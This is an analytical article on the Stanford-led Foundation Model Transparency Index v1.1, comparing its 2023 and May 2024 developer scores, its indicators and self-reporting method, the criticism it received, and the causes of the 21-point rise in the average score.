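# The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1 (May 2024)

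## What the index measures and what it found in October 2023

The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1 rates AI developers from 0 to 100 on how much they make public about their main model. Rishi Bommasani, Kevin Klyman and five colleagues at Stanford, Princeton and MIT released this second edition in May 2024. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the average developer scored 58, up from 37 in the first edition of October 2023.

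The study has had more than one title. The team released the results as "v1.1" and in July 2024 posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv as *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1: May 2024*. The title of the journal version, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2025) in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, replaces the version number with the year. The journal version of the first edition, v1.0, is likewise titled *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

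A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that people can adapt to many uses. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), which launched the first edition, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, on which Khan Academy had built a tutor, Stripe a fraud detector and Morgan Stanley an internal chatbot. Building such a model takes vast amounts of data and computation, while adapting it takes comparatively little. A few companies therefore make the models that thousands of businesses and millions of consumers depend on.

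Those outsiders want to know different things. Writers and artists want to know whether the training data includes their work, and people whose personal details are online want to know whether it includes those details. Data labor, the work of writing, labeling and cleaning training data, raises questions about pay and exposure to violent material. Compute, the computation used in training, consumes electricity and causes carbon emissions. A business that builds on a model needs to know its risks and whether anyone has tested for them. Without figures on use, nobody outside the company can tell whom a model affects. In *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a launch article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), Bommasani said that without transparency, "regulators can't even pose the right questions".

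Developers have reasons to withhold information. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it left GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute and dataset out of its technical report. The index team tried to write indicators that mostly avoid conflict with these concerns, reasoning that answering a precise question about an appeals procedure, for example, reveals little to a rival or a criminal.

### The 100 indicators

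An indicator is a yes-or-no question about disclosure. The team drew its 100 indicators from earlier research on documenting datasets and models, and from public concerns about AI and older technologies such as social media. Outside researchers helped settle the list. The indicators are grouped into three domains, which range from what goes into building a model to the people who use it, and the domains are divided into 23 subdomains.

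| Domain | Indicators | Subdomains, with the number of indicators in each |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream (what goes into building the model) | 32 | data 10, data labor 7, compute 7, methods 4, data access 2, data mitigations 2 |
| Model (its properties) | 33 | risks 7, model basics 6, capabilities 5, model mitigations 5, model access 3, limitations 3, trustworthiness 2, inference 2 |
| Downstream (its release and use) | 35 | distribution 7, impact 7, usage policy 5, model behavior policy 3, user data protection 3, model updates 3, feedback 3, user interface 2, downstream documentation 2 |

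"Mitigations" are steps to reduce a risk, and "inference" means running a finished model. Each indicator earns 0 or 1, and all count equally, so the total is the number of indicators that earn a 1. The researchers chose binary scores because a single threshold leaves less room for judgment, and they accepted that a partial disclosure would then score the same as none. Because the weights are equal, naming the kinds of input a model accepts earns as much as publishing data workers' wages. The data subdomain can also add up to ten points to a total, while data access can add only two.

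Each indicator's definition comes with scoring notes that determine how hard the point is to earn. In the upstream domain, the "data sources" indicator is defined by the question "For all data used in building the model, are the data sources disclosed?" To earn the point, a developer has to break the data down in a way readers can understand, such as by named websites, databases or suppliers. The notes explicitly exclude statements that the data comes from the internet or from "licensed sources". Only Hugging Face met this standard in 2023.

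The "model size" indicator, from the model domain, covers every component of the model. The developer must give the size in suitable units, normally parameters (the numerical values that a model learns in training), to at least one significant figure, as in "500 billion parameters". Eight of the ten developers in the 2023 edition did not give the figure.

A developer satisfies the "Geographic statistics" indicator, in the downstream domain, if it publishes figures on where people use the model. Any meaningful disclosure by country counts, even a vague or incomplete one, but no developer provided one.

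All 100 indicators measure disclosure rather than good conduct, so a high total does not guarantee safety or fairness. A company that admits to paying less than a living wage gets the point for wages, and so does one that reports paying nothing. A developer can earn the point on redress by stating that harmed users have no way to seek it. Bommasani and colleagues wanted to give regulators, journalists and customers facts they could act on, and they acknowledged that companies often keep bad practices unless the public or a government presses them to change.

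### The 2023 scores

For the 2023 edition, the researchers chose ten companies for their influence and variety. They scored each company on its flagship model, which they judged to be its most prominent or most capable. Three were open developers, meaning anyone could download their models' weights (the learned parameters). The other seven were closed, and most of them let outsiders query the model through a programming interface without releasing the weights.

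The team used only information that the developers had published by September 15, 2023. For each indicator, they ran keyword searches of a developer's website, read the first ten results and archived the pages that supported a score. Two researchers then independently scored all 1,000 pairs of indicator and developer. They agreed on 85.2% of the pairs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers resolved their disagreements by discussion.

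The companies then had two weeks to contest their scores. All ten replied, and eight contested an average of 8.75 scores each, which raised their totals by an average of 1.25 points. Many of the objections rested on a misreading of an indicator, so the team tightened some definitions.

| Developer | Flagship model | Weights | Upstream points (of 32) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2 | open | 14 | 54 |
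| Hugging Face | BLOOMZ | open | 21 | 53 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | closed | 7 | 48 |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 2 | open | 16 | 47 |
| Google | PaLM 2 | closed | 6 | 40 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | closed | 5 | 36 |
| Cohere | Command | closed | 3 | 34 |
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | closed | 0 | 25 |
| Inflection | Inflection-1 | closed | 0 | 21 |
| Amazon | Titan Text | closed | 0 | 12 |

The mean score was 37 and the top score was 54. An Amazon spokesperson called it "premature" to judge Titan Text while the model was still in private preview, as reported in Axios' *AI developers are failing on transparency, new index shows* (2023). The complaint is partly fair, because a search of public documents on a fixed date will find less about a product that has not fully launched. Inflection-1, which ranked next to last, had no programming interface yet either. But AI21 Labs also scored zero on the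 upstream indicators, even though its Jurassic-2 was already available through one.

Most of the gap between open and closed developers comes from the upstream domain, where open developers earned 53% of the points and closed developers 9%. On downstream indicators, open developers earned 49% and closed developers 43%. Without the upstream points, OpenAI leads Meta 41 to 40, and Cohere and Anthropic tie with Stability AI at 31. The small downstream gap is a little surprising, because a closed developer that runs its own interface can watch how people use its model, while an open developer can't track the weights after release. *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?* (2023), the team's launch post, remarked on this. In theory, closed developers should have scored much higher on use, but they mostly did not publish the information they had.

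Among the larger subdomains, impact scored lowest, at 11%, or 8 of a possible 70 points across the ten developers. No developer disclosed which market sectors or how many people its model affected, and none published a usage report. Data labor and compute each scored 17%, with a few developers earning most of the points in both. Hugging Face earned 6 of the 12 points on data labor, with a model for which volunteers had supplied data. Meta and Stability AI earned 8 of the 12 on compute. Several companies published enough for a reader to estimate or set an upper limit on their training compute, but none stated the number of operations. The data subdomain scored 20%, and no developer gave the copyright or license status of its training data, a matter then before the courts.

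Developers disclosed far more about their models' capabilities (62%) than about their risks (24%). Only two published examples of their model's limitations. None published rigorous tests of several kinds of deliberate misuse, such as fraud or disinformation.

The team was optimistic mainly because at least one developer scored on 82 of the 100 indicators, and more than one on 71. Meta, the leader, missed 28 points that some competitor had earned. Bommasani and colleagues inferred that developers could become much more open without serious damage to their business, since rivals had already disclosed the same things and stayed in business. This seems right for change logs, usage policies and other plain documentation, but it is less convincing for training data. Only Hugging Face satisfied the indicators on data sources, how the developer selected them, who employed the data workers, and where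 those workers lived. Its model came out of BigScience, an open research collaboration that set out to share what it built. Its disclosures are therefore weak evidence that a company could publish the same details without serious damage if it treats its dataset as a trade secret or fears a copyright suit.

### Towards a second round

The team had planned from the start to repeat the index, and in December 2023 it added an advisory board. Stanford HAI announced the five members in *CRFM Names Advisory Board for the Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). CRFM, the Center for Research on Foundation Models, is the Stanford group that runs the index. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, became chair. The other members were the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, the legal scholar Daniel E. Ho, the philosopher Danielle Allen and the economist Daron Acemoglu. According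 to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the board would advise on how to measure transparency, how companies should disclose information, and how to compute and present the scores.

In early February 2024, the team announced in Stanford CRFM's *Plans for v1.1 of the Foundation Model Transparency Index* that it would keep the 100 indicators but have developers supply the information themselves. Later that month, the team argued more broadly for this kind of disclosure in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that every developer regularly publish a standard report on its models.

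They took the idea from social media and telecommunications. Google published an early report of this kind in 2010, disclosing more than 1,200 government requests from 36 jurisdictions for user information or content removal. Others followed, many of them after Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance in 2013. Six companies produced such reports in 2012, over 60 did in 2015, and 88 had done so by 2021. Voluntary reporting later slowed, and X, formerly Twitter, stopped updating its transparency page.

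From this history the authors drew six design principles. Platforms' reports already followed three of them reasonably well. They put the information in one place, arranged it under predictable headings and, at their best, gave readers the context to interpret it. The reports mostly did not follow the other three. Platforms decided for themselves what to include, so they could leave out anything unflattering. They did not use a common format, which made comparison difficult. They also often did not explain how they calculated a statistic, although even a count of users depends on how a company treats duplicate accounts.

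The European Union's Digital Services Act, which sets reporting duties for large platforms, had begun to bring out information through a fixed list of questions. The Act required X to state how many content moderators it had for each language. X reported more than 2,000 whose primary language was English, and no more than two each for Polish, Dutch, Italian and several others.

The 100 indicators would serve as the fixed list for foundation models. The proposal asked for far more than governments did at the time. The six laws, bills and voluntary codes examined in the proposal called for between 5 and 30 of the 100 items, as the policy analyst Tim Bernard noted in an outside review, *Constructing Transparency Reporting for AI Foundation Models* (2024). A better template would not solve another problem Bernard raised, which is that outsiders can seldom check what social media companies put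 in their reports. He expected the same of AI developers unless the law gave independent auditors or researchers access.

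## How developers reported and were scored in the May 2024 round

The team began recruiting companies before it published that proposal. In December 2023 and January 2024, it contacted the leadership of 19 developers and asked each to report on its flagship model for all 100 indicators. Fourteen agreed, including eight scored in the 2023 edition and six new ones (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*).

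| Developer | Flagship model in 2024 | Weights | Flagship model in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adept | Fuyu-8B | open | (new) |
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | closed | Jurassic-2 |
| Aleph Alpha | Luminous Supreme | closed | (new) |
| Amazon | Titan Text Express | closed | Titan Text |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 | closed | Claude 2 |
| BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow | StarCoder | open | BLOOMZ (Hugging Face) |
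| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra API | closed | PaLM 2 |
| IBM | Granite | closed | (new) |
| Meta | Llama 2 | open | Llama 2 |
| Microsoft | Phi-2 | open | (new) |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B | open | (new) |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | closed | GPT-4 |
| Stability AI | Stable Video Diffusion | open | Stable Diffusion 2 |
| Writer | Palmyra-X | closed | (new) |

StarCoder, a model that generates computer code, came from BigCode, an open research collaboration that Hugging Face and ServiceNow support. The index team scored BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow as one developer. Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral were the first developers in the index with headquarters in the European Union.

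The other five companies contacted were 01.AI, Cohere, Databricks, Inflection and xAI. Bommasani and colleagues name only Cohere and Inflection as having declined. Stanford CRFM had counted 18 companies rather than 19 in its February plan. Eleven expected to take part, four were still checking whether they had the capacity, and three, which it did not name, had declined for lack of capacity. Cohere and Inflection had scored 34 and 21 in 2023, below the average of 37. Without them, the 2023 average rises to 39, so their absence accounts for part of any improvement between the two editions.

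### From first report to publication

The 14 developers submitted their reports in February. The team scored them in March and sent the scores back in April for the developers to contest. This last stage, which had taken two weeks in 2023, ran for several weeks through emails and video meetings. That may be why a launch planned for April slipped to May. Developers could also gain points during these exchanges by disclosing more, so the published reports differ from those first submitted.

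Each company checked the final text of its report and approved its release. The project's online repository, Foundation Model Transparency Index, holds the reports, the scores and the definitions of the indicators, and anyone may reuse them with attribution. The reports also show where a developer scored 0 on an indicator but still gave useful information.

The researchers stopped searching the web themselves for several reasons. A search could miss documents, and it could turn up passages that were only loosely related to an indicator and so left more to the scorer's judgment. It also took a lot of work and could find only what was already public. Bommasani and colleagues reasoned that companies' answers should be complete, because companies know their own models best and have a strong incentive to present them well. They also hoped that a direct request would prompt companies to release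 information they had never considered releasing.

Critics of the 2023 edition had already given an example of a missed document. In October 2023, Nathan Lambert, SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron published a long response on the blog of EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that had contributed to BLOOMZ. They pointed out that BLOOMZ had lost the point for disclosing who owned its training hardware, although the owner is named in the BLOOMZ paper, which the model's documentation links to. They rescored BLOOMZ at 85, compared with the official 53. As they acknowledged, they or their institutions had worked on the model, and some of the extra points rest on their disagreement with the indicators. But anyone can check the hardware claim by reading the paper.

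In a footnote, Bommasani and colleagues partly defended the 2023 method. They questioned whether information makes a company transparent if a systematic and laborious search does not find it. Their doubt is reasonable, and it means that the 2023 scores partly measured how easy information was to find. Ease of finding information affected the 2024 scores much less, because the companies submitted the information to the scorers.

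### How the team scored the reports

As in 2023, two researchers scored each developer-indicator pair, of which there were now 1,400. They agreed on 85.3% and settled the other 206 by discussion. The agreement rate was almost the same as in the first edition, even though the team had expected developers' direct answers to leave less room for judgment. Perhaps most of the difficulty was in deciding where an indicator's threshold falls, which both editions required.

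The 206 disagreements average almost 15 indicators per developer. The EleutherAI critics had wanted the 2023 index to reflect such disagreements with error bars or a lower score on the disputed indicator. The 2024 totals also lack error bars, so differences of a few points between developers should be read with caution.

Many scores depended on whether the developer had disclosed information explicitly, either by stating it or by pointing to the document that contained it. Scorers could not award a point for something a reader might infer from other facts. This rule was hard to meet in 2023, when the researchers applied it to documents written for other purposes. It became easier to meet once each answer was listed with its question.

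When a disclosure narrowly missed the threshold, the team usually gave the point. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (2024) also ruled out "not applicable" as an answer. A developer that considered a question irrelevant to its model still had to answer it or lose the point. It could often earn the point by stating that it did not do the thing in question, as with redress.

The scorers belonged to the research team, some of whose members had past ties to companies in the index. Percy Liang had been a postdoctoral researcher at Google and a consultant to Microsoft, and Sayash Kapoor had worked at Meta, then called Facebook. A footnote in a later version of the paper suggests independent scorers. Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) disclosed in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that Klyman took up a role at Google in October 2025, well after the 2024 scores came out.

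### A worked example: Writer's training figures

Writer, an American startup that sells AI writing tools to businesses, reported on its closed model Palmyra-X. It said training used 1,024 Nvidia A100 graphics processors (GPUs) for 74 days. It put the total at 910,000 GPU hours, where a GPU hour is one GPU running for one hour. It also reported 8.2 × 10^23 computing operations, 812 megawatt-hours of electricity and emissions equivalent to 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

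These figures bear on five of the seven compute indicators:

| Indicator | What it asks for | Writer's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Compute hardware | type and number of the main chips | 1,024 A100s |
| Development duration | time taken to build the model | 74 days |
| Compute usage | amount of computation | 8.2 × 10^23 operations |
| Energy usage | energy spent on building the model | 812 MWh |
| Carbon emissions | carbon emitted as a result | 207 tonnes |

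The remaining two cover who owns the hardware and what other environmental effects the developer knows of. Writer's answers clearly improve on the 2023 edition, in which no developer stated its number of operations.

However, 1,024 chips running 24 hours a day for 74 days would accumulate about 1.82 million GPU hours, twice the number Writer reported. One innocent explanation would be that the chips were idle half the time, or that only half of them were used for the model. The report's other figures can be used to test this.

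| Implied by Writer's other figures | With 910,000 GPU hours | With 1.82 million GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second on each chip | 250 trillion | 125 trillion |
| Share of an A100's peak speed (312 trillion) | 80% | 40% |
| Average power for each chip | 892 watts | 446 watts |

Large training runs commonly reach about 40% of a chip's peak speed, and 80% would be extraordinary. The highest-power version of the A100 is rated at 400 watts, so 446 watts is about right once cooling and other equipment are included, while 892 watts is far too much. Both checks support the larger number of chip-hours. The stated 910,000 is almost exactly what 512 chips would accumulate in 74 days, so Writer most likely counted half the chips or halved the total by mistake. The checks are not fully independent, because Writer may have calculated its energy use from the chips' running time, but if so,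 it probably used the larger number.

The slip need not affect Writer's score, since the report gives the duration in days and the computation in operations, and none of the five indicators depends on the GPU hours. The researchers judged whether an answer was explicit and precise enough to meet the threshold, but their published method has no step for testing whether it was true. Stanford CRFM (2024) describes the reports as validated, meaning that the companies confirmed their own reports. The inconsistency remained after two scorers and weeks of correspondence, though a single multiplication exposes it. An outsider has even less chance of catching a wrong figure that is consistent with the others, such as a false wage.

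Lambert (2023), in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, objected that the first edition compared open models directly with closed ones, although outsiders cannot verify most of what a company claims about a closed model. The move to self-reporting made his objection stronger, because the companies now wrote the evidence themselves. Open weights help only in part, since anyone can count the parameters of a downloaded model, but the weights don't show how much electricity was used or what the data workers earned.

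### Which companies and models the index judged

In 2023 the researchers picked each company's flagship model, and some of their choices were contentious. For the BigScience project they picked BLOOMZ, an offshoot of BLOOM. The EleutherAI critics thought the obvious flagship was BLOOM itself, which its makers had built to demonstrate transparent development. In 2024 the researchers let each company choose its own model to avoid such disputes. They advised companies to consider which model had used the most resources, had the most advanced capabilities and had the greatest effect on society.

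Letting each company choose the model it is scored on avoids disputes over the choice, but it also lets a company put forward a model that it finds easy to document. Mistral chose Mistral 7B, although it had released a larger and more capable model, Mixtral 8x7B, in December 2023. Microsoft chose Phi-2, which has only 2.7 billion parameters. Both companies may have had good reasons, and the guidance allows for them. The score describes what a company discloses about the one model it chose, not about everything it makes.

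The index also left out organizations that are not companies, such as EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle. Bommasani and colleagues explained in 2023 that they wanted established companies whose progress they could follow over the years, and that proposed regulation was also aimed at companies. This suits an index meant to put pressure on business, but it excludes some of the most open developers. EleutherAI had released both the weights of its Neo-X model and the Pile, the dataset used to train it, which few companies in the index would do. The average score therefore describes commercial practice and is a poor guide to how open a developer can be. The exclusion was not strict, since BigCode was included through its two corporate backers.

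The team held every developer to the same threshold on each indicator, whether it sold to other firms or directly to consumers, because thresholds that varied with the business model would have made the scores hard to compare. That reason is fair, but a developer that sells to other firms may have little contact with the people who end up using its model. It may therefore find questions about notices to users or the number of people affected harder to answer than a company with its own chatbot does. Some of the difference between two developers' total scores may then come from what they sell.

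### Criticism of the indicators

The EleutherAI critics' broadest complaint was that the indicators measure how well a company documents a commercial product. Many indicators cover the users, accounts, terms of service and enforcement team of a hosted service, whereas a model released for research is a finished object that anyone can download. The critics counted more than ten questions that made no sense for BLOOMZ. For example, Hugging Face could not know how many people its model affected, and the critics thought that secretly monitoring users to find out would betray their trust.

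Bommasani and colleagues had already touched on this difficulty in the 2023 paper that the critics were answering. They argued that an open developer can be fully transparent by making clear how far it monitors use, and that the platforms distributing a model could pass figures back to its developer. They had also told the critics that they would give points to a developer that said it did not store or sell user data. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to disclaim in advance everything that someone might ask about. That objection was fair in 2023 but much weaker in 2024, because every developer had the list of questions and could write "none" where that was true. The same applies to their complaint that a developer lost a point for not mentioning that it had received no government inquiries. StarCoder, an open model from a research collaboration, also came first in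 the 2024 ranking, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the list only suits hosted services.

Other complaints applied equally in 2024 because the indicators had not changed. The critics calculated that releasing a model's weights and training data, which researchers see as the core of openness, earns only three points that a closed developer can't get. One is for full access to the model and two are for access to the data. The team had argued that open weights also help with five further indicators, including the change log and the policy on retiring old versions, but the critics found that OpenAI had earned all five for GPT-4 without releasing its weights. Some topics also count more than once. A developer can earn one point for describing its model's limitations, another for demonstrating them and a third for having outsiders evaluate them.

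Lambert made a similar objection in the comments on the newsletter AI Snake Oil, where he called it a fundamental flaw that GPT-4 scored so close to Llama 2 and BLOOMZ. A member of the team replied that he was "exactly right" about details of the model and its training, and pointed him to the upstream domain, where BLOOMZ had earned three times as many points as GPT-4. The upstream score, rather than the total, is the relevant measure of whether researchers could study or rebuild a model.

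The critics also predicted that companies would tailor their disclosures to the index's list. A business could hire people to produce a document for each item, whether or not the documents were informative, and large companies could most easily afford to. Self-reporting made this more likely, since companies now received the list as a form to fill in. Bommasani and colleagues consider it a benefit that companies can use the list as a target, because it shows them exactly what to disclose and helps employees who are already arguing for more openness.

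The worry matters more for some indicators than for others. A company must tell the public something about where people use its model to earn the point for geographic statistics, but it can fill a guide to responsible use with generalities. The evidence is mixed on whether larger companies had an advantage. Three companies declined to take part for lack of capacity, which suggests that the work was a burden. But nine of the 14 participants were startups by the team's classification, and BigCode (with its partners), Aleph Alpha and AI21 Labs took the top three places, ahead of Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and IBM.

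## What the May 2024 scores showed

The average score in May 2024 was 57.93 out of 100, and the median was 57. BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow led with 85 points for StarCoder, and Adept came last with 33. Scores were higher than in 2023 but about as spread out. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* gives a standard deviation of 13.98, compared with 14.2 in 2023.

| Developer | Weights | Upstream (of 32) | Model (of 33) | Downstream (of 35) | Total 2024 | Total 2023 |
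|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow | open | 32 | 25 | 28 | 85 | 53 (Hugging Face) |
| AI21 Labs | closed | 21 | 25 | 29 | 75 | 25 |
| Aleph Alpha | closed | 21 | 25 | 29 | 75 | (new) |
| IBM | closed | 22 | 22 | 20 | 64 | (new) |
| Microsoft | open | 20 | 18 | 24 | 62 | (new) |
| Meta | open | 15 | 25 | 20 | 60 | 54 |
| Stability AI | open | 17 | 16 | 25 | 58 | 47 |
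| Writer | closed | 20 | 17 | 19 | 56 | (new) |
| Mistral | open | 15 | 19 | 21 | 55 | (new) |
| Anthropic | closed | 7 | 21 | 23 | 51 | 36 |
| OpenAI | closed | 7 | 20 | 22 | 49 | 48 |
| Google | closed | 6 | 18 | 23 | 47 | 40 |
| Amazon | closed | 3 | 19 | 19 | 41 | 12 |
| Adept | open | 1 | 14 | 18 | 33 | (new) |

On average, developers earned 46% of the upstream points, 61% of the model points and 65% of the downstream points. Scores also varied most in the upstream domain, where the standard deviation was 8.8 points, compared with 3.6 in each of the other two domains. BigCode and its partners earned all 32 upstream points, while Adept earned one, for disclosing who owned its hardware.

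Without the upstream points, BigCode drops to third with 53, one point behind AI21 Labs and Aleph Alpha. OpenAI, IBM and Microsoft tie at 42, so IBM's 15-point overall lead over OpenAI comes entirely from the upstream points, which cover how the companies built their models.

Developers scored highest on user interface (93%), which covers telling people they are dealing with an AI system and showing them disclaimers. They scored 89% on each of capabilities, model basics and downstream documentation. Customers need this kind of information before they can use a model, so developers benefit from publishing it. Ten of the 14 developers disclosed their model's size, compared with two of ten in 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not.

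The weakest subdomains were data access (7%), impact (15%), trustworthiness (29%) and model mitigations (31%). Trustworthiness covers tests for problems such as unreliability and made-up answers. Six developers reported such tests, but only AI21 Labs and Aleph Alpha gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Developers still disclosed far more about their models' capabilities than about their risks. The risks score rose from 24% to 47%, but the capabilities score rose from 62% to 89%, so the gap grew slightly. Anthropic, BigCode, Google and IBM earned the point for testing several kinds of deliberate misuse, which no developer had earned in 2023.

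Every developer scored zero on four indicators in the impact subdomain: affected market sectors, affected individuals, usage reports and geographic statistics. The public therefore could not learn which industries relied on a model, how many people it affected, how it was used or where its users were. The few impact points developers earned were for having a way to monitor use (eight developers), listing applications built on the model (four) and explaining how harmed users could seek redress (three).

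At least one developer scored on each of the other 96 indicators, and more than one scored on 89. The team again took this as a sign that every developer could disclose much more. Only one developer scored on each of the remaining seven, and on six of them it was BigCode. Those six all concern training data: who created it, its copyright and license status, the personal information in it, and two forms of outside access. But BigCode is a research collaboration that works with computer code, and public code often carries an explicit license, while web text seldom does. BigCode's example is therefore a weak guide to what a company training on web text could disclose, much as BLOOMZ was in 2023.

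### Open and closed developers

Six of the 14 developers had released their model's weights. The median open developer scored 59 and the median closed developer 53.5. The averages are much closer, at 58.8 and 57.3, because Adept is open while AI21 Labs and Aleph Alpha, which tied for second place, are closed. (Aleph Alpha gives its weights to some customers, but the team counted it as closed because the public cannot download them.)

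The large upstream gap between open and closed developers in 2023 had mostly gone by May 2024. Open developers earned 52% of the upstream points, about the same as before, while closed developers rose from 9% to 42%. But the closed developers fell into two distinct groups. IBM, AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer earned 20 to 22 upstream points each, at least as many as any open developer except BigCode, so a company can evidently document how it built a model without releasing the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon earned only 3 to 7 each. These four, three of which made the leading chatbots of the time, accounted for most of the upstream points that closed developers missed.

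Closed developers scored higher than open developers on policies and risks. The median closed developer earned two more of the five usage policy points than the median open developer, and one more of the three points for model behavior policy, mainly by explaining how it enforced its rules. On risks, the median closed developer earned 4 of 7 points and the median open developer earned 1.5. Closed developers also led on model mitigations, partly because open developers often lost points by not stating that they had applied no mitigations. StarCoder, which had the highest overall score, earned none of the five mitigation points.

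Open and closed developers had the same median score on downstream indicators, 22.5 points. As in 2023, closed developers could more easily observe how people used their models but published no more about it than open developers did.

The team also found that members of the AI Alliance, which often argues for releasing weights, outscored the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) by a median of 12 points. Each industry group had only four scores, so the comparison adds little to the table above.

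### What explains the 21-point rise

About two-thirds of the rise came from new information. All 14 developers disclosed information that had not been public before the round began, covering an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some of it earned no points, but the rest added 14.2 points to the average score. Without these disclosures, the average would have been about 43.7.

At least four developers provided new information on each of 26 indicators, many of them about data labor and compute, as Prithvi Iyer (2024) noted in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index: What Changed in 6 Months?*, a summary for the website Tech Policy Press. Six companies gave new details about how much computation they used, four about their training time, and four about their energy use. AI21 Labs reported carbon emissions of 200 to 300 tonnes for Jurassic-2. It also published its first model card, a standard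 summary of a model's properties and limits, while Aleph Alpha and Stability AI substantially revised theirs.

These disclosures made compute the most improved subdomain, raising its average score from 17% to 51%, or by 2.4 indicators per developer. Model behavior policy rose from 23% to 69% and usage policy from 44% to 76%. (*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* gives 57% for usage policy in its text, but the scores it publishes for each developer average 76%.) The policy points were comparatively easy to earn, since a company mainly had to state whether it had a policy and how it enforced it.

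That leaves 6.7 points of the rise to explain. About 2.4 come from the absence of Cohere and Inflection, because the other eight companies had averaged 39.4 in 2023. The six newcomers slightly lowered the 2024 average, scoring 57.5 against 58.3 for the returning developers. The remaining four points or so probably have several causes, including documents that the 2023 search had missed, clearer answers, and better documentation for newer models. The published averages do not separate these causes. The breakdown is also approximate, because the 14.2 points are an average that includes the newcomers.

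Comparing the same companies over time avoids the problem of a changing field. All eight returning developers improved, by an average of 19 points:

| Developer | Change in total | Same flagship model in both editions? |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | +50 | yes |
| Hugging Face (with BigCode and ServiceNow in 2024) | +32 | no |
| Amazon | +29 | no |
| Anthropic | +15 | no |
| Stability AI | +11 | no |
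| Google | +7 | no |
| Meta | +6 | yes |
| OpenAI | +1 | yes |

The three developers that kept the same model also improved by an average of 19 points. But AI21 Labs accounts for 50 of the 57 points they gained, and three companies are too few to show whether changing models affected scores. For the other five, it is hard to separate the effect of a different model from the effect of a change in the company's openness. For example, Amazon's 2023 model was still in private preview, and Hugging Face's 2024 model came from a different collaboration.

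AI21 Labs earned no upstream points for Jurassic-2 in 2023 and 21 for the same model in 2024. The company had already built the model, so it presumably had most of the newly disclosed information in 2023 and published it when asked. OpenAI answered the same 100 questions about GPT-4 and gained one point. Direct requests seem to increase disclosure mainly when a company has no strong objection to answering.

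The team drew on two precedents to conclude that the index "likely contributes" to greater transparency. The first was the 2018 Ranking Digital Rights index, which ranked 26 technology and telecommunications companies on free expression and privacy. Kogen (2022) read the project's internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the ranking had clearly influenced companies. The team expected its own index to work in similar ways, partly by drawing the attention of journalists, investors and customers.

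The second precedent was an audit of face recognition. Buolamwini and Gebru showed that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii performed much worse for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, Raji and Buolamwini retested the three systems and added systems from Amazon and Kairos. The three original systems had narrowed their gaps considerably, while the two new ones had gaps about as large as the original three had in the first audit. This is fairly good evidence that the audit made a difference, because the two new systems show what may happen without one.

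The same comparison gives no such result for the transparency index, where returning developers scored less than one point higher than newcomers. The 2023 ranking may still have had an effect, because the newcomers volunteered, could read the 2023 results, and received the same list of questions. That makes them a poor stand-in for companies that the index had not influenced. Companies that declined to take part would have made a better comparison, but the team did not score them from a web search as it had done in 2023.

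There is much stronger evidence that companies disclosed more because they were asked than because they were ranked. The team counted information as new only if it first appeared in a company's report or if the company changed its documents in response to the process. So much new information probably would not have come out in those few months if nobody had asked. Governments were also pressing for disclosure at the time, which may have made companies more willing to answer. Klyman and colleagues reported lower scores in 2025, so the effect may not last without repeated pressure.

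### Data labor and data access

The rise in the data labor score from 17% to 50%, one of the largest gains in the index, is easy to misread. BigCode (with its partners), Microsoft and Mistral said that they had used no data labor from outside their own organizations, and each earned all seven points. Those points made up almost half of Mistral's upstream total. Without these three developers, the data labor score is 36%.

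Their answers are useful and rightly earn points, but readers can't learn from them how AI companies treat the outside workers they do hire. Among developers that disclosed using such workers, only Stability AI disclosed their wages. Anthropic had earned the wage point for Claude 2 and lost it with Claude 3. Some of the improvement is still real, since 36% is about twice the 2023 figure, though Stability AI alone accounts for a quarter of the points behind it.

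Data access fell from 20% to 7%, the only subdomain that did not improve. It has two indicators, one for letting outsiders query the training data and one for giving them direct access to it. In the 2023 scores reported by Bommasani and colleagues, only BLOOMZ and Stable Diffusion 2 earned these points, with two each, for a total of four out of a possible 20. In 2024 only StarCoder earned any, with two out of a possible 28.

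Hugging Face kept its data access points when it changed models, but Stability AI lost both of its points when it moved from Stable Diffusion 2 to Stable Video Diffusion. If Stability AI had kept them, the 2024 figure would have been 14%, so its change of flagship model accounts for about half of the fall. The rest comes from averaging over more companies. No developer lost a data access point on a model that appeared in both editions.

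*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* attributes the decline to the legal risks of disclosing training data. Those risks explain the decline poorly, because one company's choice of model and the addition of four companies to the index are enough to produce it. They may well explain why 13 of the 14 developers scored zero, and perhaps why Stability AI did not open the data behind its video model.

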